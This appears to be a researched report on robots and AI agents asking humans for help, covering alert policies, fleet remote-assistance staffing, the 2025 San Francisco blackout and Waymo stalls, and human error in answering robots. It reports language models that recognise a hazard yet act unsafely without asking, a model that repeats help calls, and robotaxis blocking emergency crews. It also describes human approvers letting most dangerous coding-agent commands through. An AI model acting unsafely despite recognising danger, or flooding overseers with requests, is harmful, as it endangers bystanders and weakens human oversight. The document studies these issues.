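The alert policy, a neural network, receives the robot's recent speed, movement and newly explored area, the time since its last alert, and maps of nearby obstacles. It estimates the long-term value of asking for help and of carrying on alone, and the robot takes the option with the higher estimate. During training, the network also predicts, as scores between 0 and 1, how much progress the robot will make alone and how much will follow if a person steps in.

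Jiang and colleagues trained the policy on recordings of 134 simulated missions. The policy gains a point when the robot explores new ground and loses one when it doesn't. The policy gains the most, 6 to 11 points, for an alert that leads to an intervention and then to progress. It loses a point for an alert if the intervention brings no progress, or if nobody responds and the robot gets going again by itself. If nobody responds and the robot stays stuck, the policy gains a point because the alert was justified.

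The policy was compared with three others in simulation. A fixed rule raised an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. A second method applied thresholds to the two predicted scores. The third, LinUCB, chose the option with the highest sum of estimated reward and a bonus for uncertainty. The simulated operators imitated the waypoints of real experts and novices from an earlier study of 27 people.

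| Method | Area explored, expert help | Area per alert, expert help | Area explored, novice help | Area per alert, novice help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rule | 199 m² | 8.3 m² | 190 m² | 4.7 m² |
| Thresholds on scores | 219 m² | 14.6 m² | 205 m² | 10.8 m² |
| LinUCB | 224 m² | 16.8 m² | 206 m² | 13.2 m² |
| Learned policy | 232 m² | 21.1 m² | 217 m² | 16.7 m² |

The learned policy made the biggest difference with novices. Compared with the fixed rule, it cut the average recovery time from 101 to 41 seconds and, judging from the figures, the number of alerts per mission from roughly 40 to 13. Much of the benefit came from the two predictions. Without them, the same learning method explored slightly less than LinUCB with both kinds of operator.

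A robot that makes progress after an alert might have freed itself without the operator's help. Jiang and colleagues therefore replayed 40 situations with and without an intervention. The robot explored 7.7 m² more on average with help (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0 m²).

The policy was then tested on a real four-legged robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot. Twenty participants, mostly novices, each supervised three 10-minute missions while also checking the robot's object detections.

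| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Recovery time | none | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Reported workload (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With the learned policy, the robot explored 14% more and raised 37% fewer alerts than with the fixed rule. Most of the alerts it avoided were unproductive, and these fell from about nine per mission to four. The difference in recovery time was not statistically significant, and participants did not trust the robot more or rate its alerts as more useful. Some said that alerts were most welcome while they were busy with the other task.

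This is good evidence that a robot can achieve more while asking for help less often, but the real-world test covered only one kind of task and left out the two stronger alternatives from the simulation. More importantly for a safety checker, the policy's reward depends on exploration, not harm. If the policy predicts that an operator cannot help, the robot carries on alone, whereas a robot facing a possible hazard should sometimes stop.

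### Requests that do not finish the job

Language models differ greatly in how often they ask for help. Zhang and colleagues let five older models call a simulated person during seven hazardous tasks. GPT-4o called in 27% of runs, Qwen 72B in 14%, InternVL 2.5 in 8%, GPT-4o mini in 2% and Qwen 7B in none.

Recognising a hazard didn't reliably lead to a request for help. In one task, the robot had to cut fruit near a person's hand. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 72B identified the danger in all 100 runs but never asked for help, and they cut the fruit unsafely every time. GPT-4o asked for help in 88 runs and finished safely in 80 of them. In the 12 runs without a request, it cut the fruit unsafely.

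GPT-4o made 168 calls for help in those 88 runs, and 80 of the calls were repeats. In some of the runs with repeats, the robot also failed to plan a movement, which the simulated help might not solve because it dealt only with the hazard. In another task, GPT-4o called seven times between failed attempts to grasp and place a knife, and still didn't finish. A budget that counts only the share of runs with a request would leave out these repeat calls. A robot should change its plan after an answer, or report that it is stuck, before it asks the same question again.

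Giving a model the option to ask for help can change its behaviour even if it never asks. Qwen 7B never asked for help, but it safely completed 37% of the electrical tasks with the option and 16% without it. Comparing results with and without the option therefore doesn't show how much the answers themselves contributed.

### Who should set the trade-off?

Any single score that combines success with human effort puts a price on attention, even if nobody states it. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, propose one for household robots that help the same person over several days:

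utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

In the simulations, a model that had seen examples of when to ask for help was very accurate but asked the most questions. Models trained to decide when to ask were also accurate and asked fewer questions.

The score is the number of correct steps divided by the total number of steps and questions. One more question therefore raises the score only if its chance of correcting a mistake is greater than the current score. A robot with a score of 0.6 should ask only if the answer has more than a 60% chance of turning a wrong action into a right one. He and colleagues acknowledge that the measure penalizes every question equally. It also treats every mistake as equally bad, so the 60% threshold may be sensible for fetching a cup but not for heating a metal bowl.

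Zhang and colleagues' cost measure penalizes help even more heavily. It adds 10,000 points for each call, as many as for failing to complete the task safely, so by Chow's rule asking would never be worthwhile. In two tasks with a hazard to a person, the help option raised GPT-4o's safe completions from 0% to 88%, but its average cost also rose, from 10,200 to 10,750 points. In the fruit task, GPT-4o made 2.1 calls for each safe completion, so asking was worthwhile if an unsafe cut is more than 2.1 times as bad as an interruption, which few people would dispute for a cut hand.

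The penalty a robot is given for asking a question matters because it affects people differently. The company pays the operators, the operators deal with the interruptions, and a bystander may be injured if the robot makes a mistake. A company that sets the penalty alone has a reason to set it high so that the robot asks less often. It would be better if whoever is accountable for safety limited the rate of harmful errors for each type of action, and the operators said how many questions they can handle carefully.

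A robot may be unable to stay within both its error limit and its limit on help requests. If no setting meets both, Lidard and colleagues' method certifies none, so the operator knows to hire more people, improve the model or give the robot fewer tasks. If the operator limits only help requests, the error rate can rise without anyone noticing.

A help rate means little without an error rate. Qwen 7B had the lowest help rate in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but it safely completed only 7% of the tasks that involved a hazard to a person. A fair comparison holds one of the two rates fixed, as Ren and colleagues did with KnowNo and Simple Set. Errors also need to be counted separately by severity, so that a misplaced mug doesn't count as much as a fire.

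## What happens when many robots ask for help at once?

A company with thousands of robots cannot give each one its own supervisor, so it runs a support team whose members answer whichever robot asks next. Robotaxi companies call this remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises the vehicle but does not steer it. The team can cope as long as the robots ask at different times, but a blackout or a storm can make hundreds ask within minutes. A robotaxi may be stopped in traffic while it waits.

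### The load on a support team

The average number of people a fleet keeps busy is the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each request takes. If 50 requests arrive per minute and each takes one minute, 50 people are busy on average.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time, or about one for every 43 vehicles. The agents answer questions from the driving software, which can use or reject their advice. They do not watch the cars continuously.

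Waymo does not publish how often its cars ask, so the request rates below are invented. They assume that all 3,000 vehicles are on the road and that an answer takes one minute on average. The waiting times come from the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan their staffing. For *N* agents and an average load of *A* busy agents, the chance that a request has to wait is

C = X / (1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*ᴺ⁻¹/(*N* − 1)! + X), where X = (*A*ᴺ/*N*!) · *N*/(*N* − *A*)

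The average wait is C/(*N* − *A*) times the length of a request.

| Requests per vehicle per hour | Agents needed on average | Requests that wait | Average wait with 70 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 50 | 0.5% | Almost none |
| 1.20 | 60 | 15% | 1 second |
| 1.30 | 65 | 44% | 5 seconds |
| 1.36 | 68 | 74% | 22 seconds |
| 1.38 | 69 | 86% | 52 seconds |
| 3.00 | 150 | Nearly all | Grows as the backlog builds |

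Waits grow steeply near full load because only spare agents can clear requests that happen to arrive together. On average, the team has 20 agents free at a load of 50 and one at a load of 69. Increasing requests by less than 2%, from 1.36 to 1.38 per hour, more than doubles the average wait.

If each car sends three requests per hour, 150 arrive each minute and the team answers 70, so the backlog initially grows by 80 a minute. Growth slows as more cars wait, because a waiting car does not send new requests. If the other cars keep asking at the same rate, the backlog levels off when about half the fleet is waiting, with each car waiting about 22 minutes per request.

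### How many robots can one person serve?

Robotics researchers have a simple estimate of this number, called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from the time a robot can work alone and the time a person needs for each interaction:

fan-out = time alone / time per interaction + 1

A robot that works alone for 59 minutes and then needs one minute of help has a fan-out of 60. A fleet of 3,000 such robots would keep 50 people busy, as in the first row of the table.

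The estimate assumes that no robot waits for an answer. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) adds the waiting time to the time per interaction. If each robot in the example waits one minute, the fan-out falls from 60 to about 30.

Cummings and Mitchell tested this with people who each supervised four simulated military drones. Including the waits lowered the number of drones one person was predicted to handle by up to 67%, and by 36% even with a highly automated system in which people stepped in only for exceptions. Most of the delay occurred because people did not notice that a drone needed them, not because they were busy with another one. A robotaxi that sends an explicit request should avoid much of this delay, although the agent still has to work out what is happening around the car.

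Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. A team of 70 reaches that limit at a load of 49. The example with one request per hour already slightly exceeds it, although almost no car has to wait. A company that wants careful answers may therefore need more staff well before a queue forms.

Each interaction can also take longer when there are more robots. Olsen and Wood point out in *Fan-out* that a person has to check which robot needs attention and recall what it was doing before solving its problem, and both steps take longer with a larger team. People also stepped in before a robot needed help, because they saw trouble coming or did not trust it. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore separates how long a robot can work alone from how long a person believes it can. In its experiment, the two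 most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle.

*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* seems to contradict this by finding that the largest useful team is never smaller than the fan-out estimate. But its simulated robots were surveying an area. A robot waiting for help in that task stops contributing but doesn't hold up the others, so an extra robot can still increase the total work done. A robotaxi waiting at an intersection can also hold up everyone behind it, so the lower estimates are more relevant to traffic.

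### One cause, hundreds of requests

The Erlang C formula assumes that requests arrive independently. If they average 50 per minute, the number in any one minute would usually be between 36 and 64, and a team of 70 could handle nearly all of the variation. Requests are not independent when many robots meet the same problem at once, whether by accident or because an attacker arranged it.

Suppose the 3,000 cars normally send 50 requests a minute, and a blackout leads 800 of them to send one extra request each within five minutes. Requests average 63 a minute over the hour, which 70 agents could handle. But in those five minutes 1,050 requests arrive and the team answers 350. The other 700 wait, the last of them for ten minutes. Once the surge ends, the team can clear only 20 more requests a minute than arrive, so the backlog takes another 35 minutes to clear.

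Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied how to staff a support centre when requests arrive in large batches. They had in mind a system that responds to one car's request by sending many simulated versions of its near future to different people, but they note that disasters create batches too. Their model treats work like water in a reservoir, where the level rises suddenly with each batch and falls as people finish tasks. If the batches double in size, the centre needs about twice as many people for the same performance. When requests are independent, the spare capacity it needs grows more slowly than the fleet.

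Goodall (2024) gives an extreme example in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*. He assumes that all cars in the United States drive themselves and that each needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's test cars in California disengaged their self-driving software in 2018. About 19,000 operators working in shifts could then support the whole country. But if an emergency made every car on the road in Boston need a remote driver at once, that city alone would need 147,000.

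### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed and waits until someone answers.

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The cars encountered dark traffic signals from about noon and had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above the usual number and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and hurried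 to park its cars or return them to their depots.

The company's figures count different things. They come from the filing, a statement to the broadcaster KQED, and Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published soon after the blackout.

| What Waymo counted | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Vehicles that operated in the affected area, noon to 11 pm | 829 |
| Stoppages of two minutes or more | 1,593 |
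| Stoppages that ended when the car drove on by itself | Over 96% |
| Cars that people had to retrieve | 62 |
| Dark signals that cars crossed | Over 7,000 |

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both mistook a count of stoppages for a count of vehicles. KQED's article referred to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but the same car could stop several times, and vehicles in the area averaged 1.9 stoppages each.

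Dividing the number of stoppages by the number of crossings does not give a failure rate, because not every stoppage involved a dark traffic light. The regulator counts any stop of at least 120 seconds in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo says its total also includes cars held up by ordinary congestion or other drivers' erratic behaviour, and that only an expert review of each case could establish whether the car needed help.

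Each stoppage lasted two minutes or more, so together they totaled at least 53 hours. The total could be much higher, but Waymo treats the detailed data as confidential. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives also declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA.

### Delayed emergency crews

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) cites reports of 42 separate incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The largest number came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. In seven incidents, stalled Waymos blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. The agency believes the true numbers were much higher, because its staff put running its service ahead of writing reports.

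Emergency dispatchers also had to wait when they phoned Waymo. Between about 3 and 8 pm, they called its hotline for first responders 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the dispatchers were handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

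Fire department records describe three cases in which a Waymo got in the way:

- At 2:20 pm, the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it so that other crews could get through.
- At 5:14 pm, dispatchers sent out an ambulance, and a stalled Waymo stopped it on the way. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
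- At 5:32 pm, dispatchers sent crews to another fire. The first arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo blocked the street for a later one. A dispatcher who called the hotline was still on hold at 5:53.

The backlog of confirmation requests probably contributed to the second and third cases, but it cannot explain the first, which happened more than two hours before the surge. The hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called it five times during another emergency, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response. A larger team for questions about traffic lights would not have solved all of these problems.

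SFMTA acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders had to move, but the city has records of at least four incidents in which they did so.

### Waymo's explanation and changes

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was small, and that they worked well in smaller outages. In December 2025, the requests overwhelmed the team. Each request may have made sense for the car that sent it, but nobody had limited how many the fleet could send at once.

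Since then, Waymo has added a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request help with dark signals less often. Because these requests share a cause, one piece of information can replace hundreds of separate answers. An alarm also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. At the March hearing, Waymo apologised and said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but KQED reported that the company could not say how many people it had added. A state law passed in 2024 gave robotaxi companies until 1 July 2026 to start connecting first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

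A car can have information about a blackout and still be unprepared for some of its consequences. Police officers directed traffic by hand at some intersections that day. Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 partly because they had trouble at such intersections, according to *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan). Storms can also affect many cars at once. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm that month and caused traffic jams.

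Extra human agents help only if their answers can get the cars moving. Police suspected a system failure when Baidu robotaxis froze in Wuhan, so answers might not have freed those cars.

The order in which agents answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed from pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering the second car in a line doesn't help while the first is still waiting, so an agent who takes the oldest request may achieve nothing. Smith suspected that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He was speculating about Waymo, but had seen the problem elsewhere in the industry. Order also mattered in the simulations in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, where robots surveyed an area much faster under another scheduling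 rule than under first come, first served. Waymo told the March hearing that it now ranks operational problems by priority.

Smith also argues that a car may not deserve to count as "level 4" if it waits for help by pausing in a traffic lane where a human driver would not. Level 4 is the industry's term for a car that needs no human to take over under the conditions it is designed for. He would prefer the car to keep moving safely or reach a minimal risk condition, and he wants the definition of that condition to include a minimum standard of safety.

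### What outsiders cannot calculate

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) how often people help their vehicles. All seven declined to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Without that rate, outsiders cannot tell how busy the agents are or how large a surge they could absorb. Waymo's published figures set only a loose limit. If an answer takes one minute, 70 agents can handle at most 1.4 requests per vehicle per hour, and if it takes 20 seconds, they can handle 4.2. The cars might ask far less often, leaving the team plenty of spare capacity, or the team might already work close to its limit on a normal day. To find out, a regulator would need the number of requests in each minute and city, the time per answer, and how quickly the company can bring in more agents. KQED quotes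 a Waymo director as saying the company can add agents when demand rises, but it gave no figures to test this.

The senator's report focuses more on where the agents work. Half of Waymo's agents are overseas, and signals take 250 milliseconds to travel one way between them and the cars, compared with 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States. The extra tenth of a second could matter when traffic is changing quickly, but it is trivial compared with a wait of several minutes, so Waymo's claim that the agents' location made no difference in the blackout is plausible. Several companies told the senator's office that their cars are often designed to reach a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over, if they cannot contact an agent in time, but some cars in San Francisco waited at intersections instead.

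These unknowns will matter more as fleets grow. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. If it kept the February ratio of agents to cars, it would then have about 470 agents on duty, and a team that large would answer independent requests even sooner than before. But if the number of cars in each city grew in the same proportion, the hypothetical blackout would produce about 5,300 extra requests instead of 800, and the last car in the queue would still wait ten minutes.

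## Do people answer robots' questions reliably?

People can answer a robot's question promptly but wrongly. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

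This account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the agent replied, but there was no crash. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled the software of 3,067 cars after similar incidents with school buses. This time the car stopped correctly and drove on only after the human agent's mistake. When the NTSB released the report in March 2026, it had not yet established why the agent answered wrongly.

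### Four causes of a wrong answer

Suppose the household robot from the earlier example sends its owner a photo of the plant with the message "The object below looks like a shadow. May I pour?" The object is really a power strip. The owner might still say yes, for any of four reasons:

- Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without adequately checking it against other evidence. The photo shows a plug, but the owner trusts the robot's guess.
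- Alarm fatigue is a reduced or slower response after many alarms, especially false ones. The robot has already asked about dozens of harmless shadows, so the owner barely looks.
- Overload means that the owner has too much else to do, and no time to study the photo.
- Lack of information means that the photo is too dark for anyone to tell.

The causes of unreliable answers call for different remedies. When a photo is too dark to show a plug, the owner needs a brighter photo rather than more rest, but a brighter photo doesn't help an owner who never looks at it.

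In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue that a person shows automation bias only if contrary evidence was available, and they exclude mistakes made under an unreasonable workload. They call the bias weak if the person never consults that evidence, and strong if the person sees it and follows the machine anyway. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue that the user is only one source of the problem, because the system's design and the organisation's rules can also encourage people to trust the system too much.

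The Austin answer doesn't look like ordinary automation bias. The car had stopped and suggested that a school bus was active, but the agent rejected the suggestion. The mistake could have come from poor video, time pressure, a long run of earlier buses that weren't active, or a simple slip. To find out which, investigators would need the video the agent saw, the time the agent took, the number of other requests waiting, and how often "No" had been the right answer to the same question.

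### Following wrong advice

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured automation bias in an experiment published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment. Eighty students used a simplified flight simulator, following a moving target with a joystick and pressing a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

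| Measure | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed events among the six that the aid did not announce | 41% | 3% |
| Wrong instructions followed | 65% | none given |
| Correct responses over all 100 events | 89% | 84% |

Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. The aid still improved their overall score because it was usually right. But a better overall score matters little for a safety checker, whose job is to catch the rare cases in which the machine is wrong.

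Professional pilots also act on incorrect automated warnings and advice. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. They could have checked five other indicators, and in a questionnaire afterwards they said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In another simulation that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, an automated checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire. 75% of the pilots who used it shut down that engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist.

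Most people who follow wrong advice seem not to have checked it fully. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, review two experiments with a simulated life-support system, in which 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. These participants had generally skipped some checks, and only a minority of those who checked everything made the error. In their own experiments, they also found that some participants looked at the contrary evidence but discounted it, and others looked at it without taking it in.

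*See No Evil, Hear No Evil* (Stock-Homburg and Nguyen, 2023) found the same bias in two experiments, with 210 and 438 people, on social robots in a corporate setting. But a robot's advice to an office worker sounds confident, while a question signals doubt, which may prompt the person to look more carefully. The cockpit results therefore apply best to questions that include the robot's own guess, such as "It looks like a shadow. May I pour?"

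### When many alarms are false

As shown earlier, most of a checker's alarms are false when real hazards are rare. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, tested how people react to unreliable alarms. They gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The rest responded to all alarms or to none.

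Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true works badly if a person cannot tell true alarms from false ones. When 25% of alarms are true, someone who responds to a random quarter of them ignores about three quarters of the real hazards. In the earlier example, only 1 alarm in 51 was real, so a person who matched that rate would respond to about 2% of alarms and ignore nearly every hazard. That rate is far below those Bliss and colleagues tested, so this is an extrapolation, and people may behave differently when someone could be injured.

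People do much better when they can check an alarm for themselves. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students steer with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge failed by leaving its safe range in 40 of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each. One group had no alarm, another had an alarm that was always right, and the other two had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. One of those two sounded at every failure but also gave 32 false alarms, while the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures.

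| Aid | Response time, all failures | Response time, failures with an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.82 s | no alarms |
| Always right | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Many misses | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

Students with many false alarms still responded to 93% of the true ones, but they took about four times as long as students with the perfect alarm, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They also accepted 35% of the false alarms. Even while the alarm was silent, they steered worse than students with the perfect alarm, so they also seem to have stopped trusting that silence meant nothing was wrong.

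Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms harm performance more than misses do. That holds for their task, where misses did little harm because the students knew the alarm was unreliable and watched the gauge themselves. A remote agent who waits for requests cannot watch every robot, so nobody may notice a hazard that the checker misses. Each group also had only eight students, and failures were far more common than hazards are for most robots.

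### Evidence from clinics and control rooms

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for alarm fatigue in everyday work. They analysed about 1.3 million reminders, for care such as vaccines and cancer screening, sent to 112 clinicians in and around New York over three and a half years. The typical clinician accepted 19% of those they received.

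Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. The likelihood of acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder, which would turn a rate of 20% into 14%. It was a further 10% lower for each increase of 5 percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated one to the same clinician about the same patient in the same year. But clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months.

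If robots' questions work the same way, repeated questions and several questions at once would do more harm than a long working day. That would be a problem for robots that repeat their calls for help, as GPT-4o did in Zhang and colleagues' fruit-cutting test. The clinical data are limited, however, because Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians instead of running an experiment. Accepting a reminder is also not the same as answering correctly, since clinicians often have good reasons to dismiss one. Timing may matter too. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, hospital staff typically reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared just as they opened a patient's chart for another purpose.

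Air traffic controllers seem to cope well with false alarms. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 warnings that two aircraft were on course to come too close. Of these, 45% were false, with a range of 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true alerts or reacted to them more slowly. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) reached the same conclusion from 497 alerts at five facilities. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at comparable centres were a nuisance.

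A likely reason is that controllers already know the traffic. They often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, so they could compare the alert with what they had seen. The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment could check a gauge, and they too responded to nearly all true alarms. A high rate of false alarms therefore doesn't by itself make people unreliable. Much depends on whether they have independent evidence and time to look at it.

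By this reasoning, a person in the same kitchen as the robot is in a position like the controller's. A remote agent, who may see a street for the first time when the question arrives, is in a much worse position. Ekpo and colleagues showed in the online game described earlier that missing information can cause problems even when people are willing to help.

### Approving an AI agent's requests

AI agents that write software offer a closer comparison to robots that ask permission. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which describes an August 2026 change that lets the agent work with fewer interruptions.

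An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic notes that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful user would approve. Measuring carelessness requires including dangerous commands on purpose and counting how many people stop them.

The software vendor Hyrax reports that in a test by Anthropic, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

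The decline within a session fits alarm fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the problem, because the testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start. They may not have recognised the danger, or they may have already had a habit of approving commands from earlier work. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve single commands by reflex. That may be right, although users can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger.

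A robot's requests resemble a coding agent's in that most are harmless and the quickest reply is yes. The error rate probably doesn't apply to robots, though. Judging a command takes technical knowledge, while almost anyone can see that a knife is close to a hand. A coding agent's user also wants the task done, while a paid remote operator has less reason to hurry a particular robot along. The decline over a session is the more useful warning, and a robot company could check for it among its own staff.

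A robot's earlier mistakes may also affect whether it gets any answer. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which 81% of people were willing to help a robot they had not seen fail, but only 59% were willing after seeing it make two major errors. Operators' experience also affects when they help. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot in tunnels, and novices stepped in earlier than more experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to free itself.

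### What wrong answers do to a guarantee

KnowNo's guarantee, like those of several later methods, assumes that people answer correctly. Without that assumption, a robot can choose the wrong action in two ways. The prediction set may leave out the right action, which happens in at most a share ε of cases. Or the set contains the right action, the robot asks, and the person picks another one. If *r* is the help rate and *h* is the share of questions that people answer wrongly, this happens in at most *rh* of cases. Together,

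failure rate ≤ ε + *rh*

This holds even if the person's errors and the robot's errors are related. The table applies it to invented numbers.

| Target error rate ε | Help rate *r* | Human error rate *h* | Limit on failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 40% | 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 80% | 15% | 13% |

Lowering the robot's target failure rate from 5% to 1% raises the guaranteed success rate by 4 percentage points if people always answer correctly. But the robot then asks twice as often, and if people answer 10% of questions wrongly, their wrong answers to the extra questions cancel that gain. If the extra questions also make people less careful and raise their error rate to 15%, the stricter target gives a weaker guarantee than the looser one.

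The true failure rate may be lower than the limit, for instance because a person notices that the right action is missing and halts the robot. The third robot in the table might therefore fail less often than the first, even though its designer can only guarantee a higher limit.

Wrong answers would also weaken published guarantees. In the office kitchen, KnowNo aimed to succeed in 85% of cases and asked for help in 67%. If people had answered 10% of its questions wrongly, Ren and colleagues could have guaranteed the right plan in only about 78% of cases.

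Wrong answers also change which questions are worth asking. Let *p* again be the chance that the robot's own choice is wrong, *E* the cost of an error and *A* the cost of a question. Acting alone costs *pE* on average, and asking costs *A* + *hE*, so the robot should ask only when

*p* > *h* + *A*/*E*

If people answer 10% of such questions wrongly, a robot with a 5% chance of being wrong should act alone, even if asking takes almost no effort. The earlier example, in which the same robot had good reason to ask about the bowl in the microwave, assumed correct answers. The robot still has good reason to ask if the owner nearly always knows which bowl is metal, because the error rate that matters is the one for that particular kind of question.

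A single error rate can also hide the mistakes that matter most. Suppose 1 alarm in 51 is real, and a person answers "harmless" every time without looking. Only 2% of the answers are wrong. With ε at 5% and a help rate of 40%, the limit on failures is only 5.8%, but the person lets through every hazard the robot refers to them. Engineers therefore need a separate error rate for hazardous cases. Operators who did as badly as the testers in Anthropic's experiment would let through 86% of the hazards referred to them, whatever target error rate the engineer chose.

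A company can get the help rate, *r*, from the robot's logs, but to measure the human error rate, *h*, it has to ask questions whose right answers it already knows. It should ask its actual operators, on their usual screens and at several levels of demand, because *h* may rise with *r*. To show with 95% confidence that operators miss fewer than 5% of hazards, a company needs 59 test hazards in a row without a miss. To show that they miss fewer than 1%, it needs about 300.

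### Options instead of yes or no

The best evidence on how a robot should word its questions comes from *I Need Your Help... or Do I?* (Roy, Smith and colleagues, 2023). In two online experiments, participants did a memory task of varying difficulty while watching a simulated robot move cargo on the International Space Station. Every 80 seconds, the robot found a storage place blocked.

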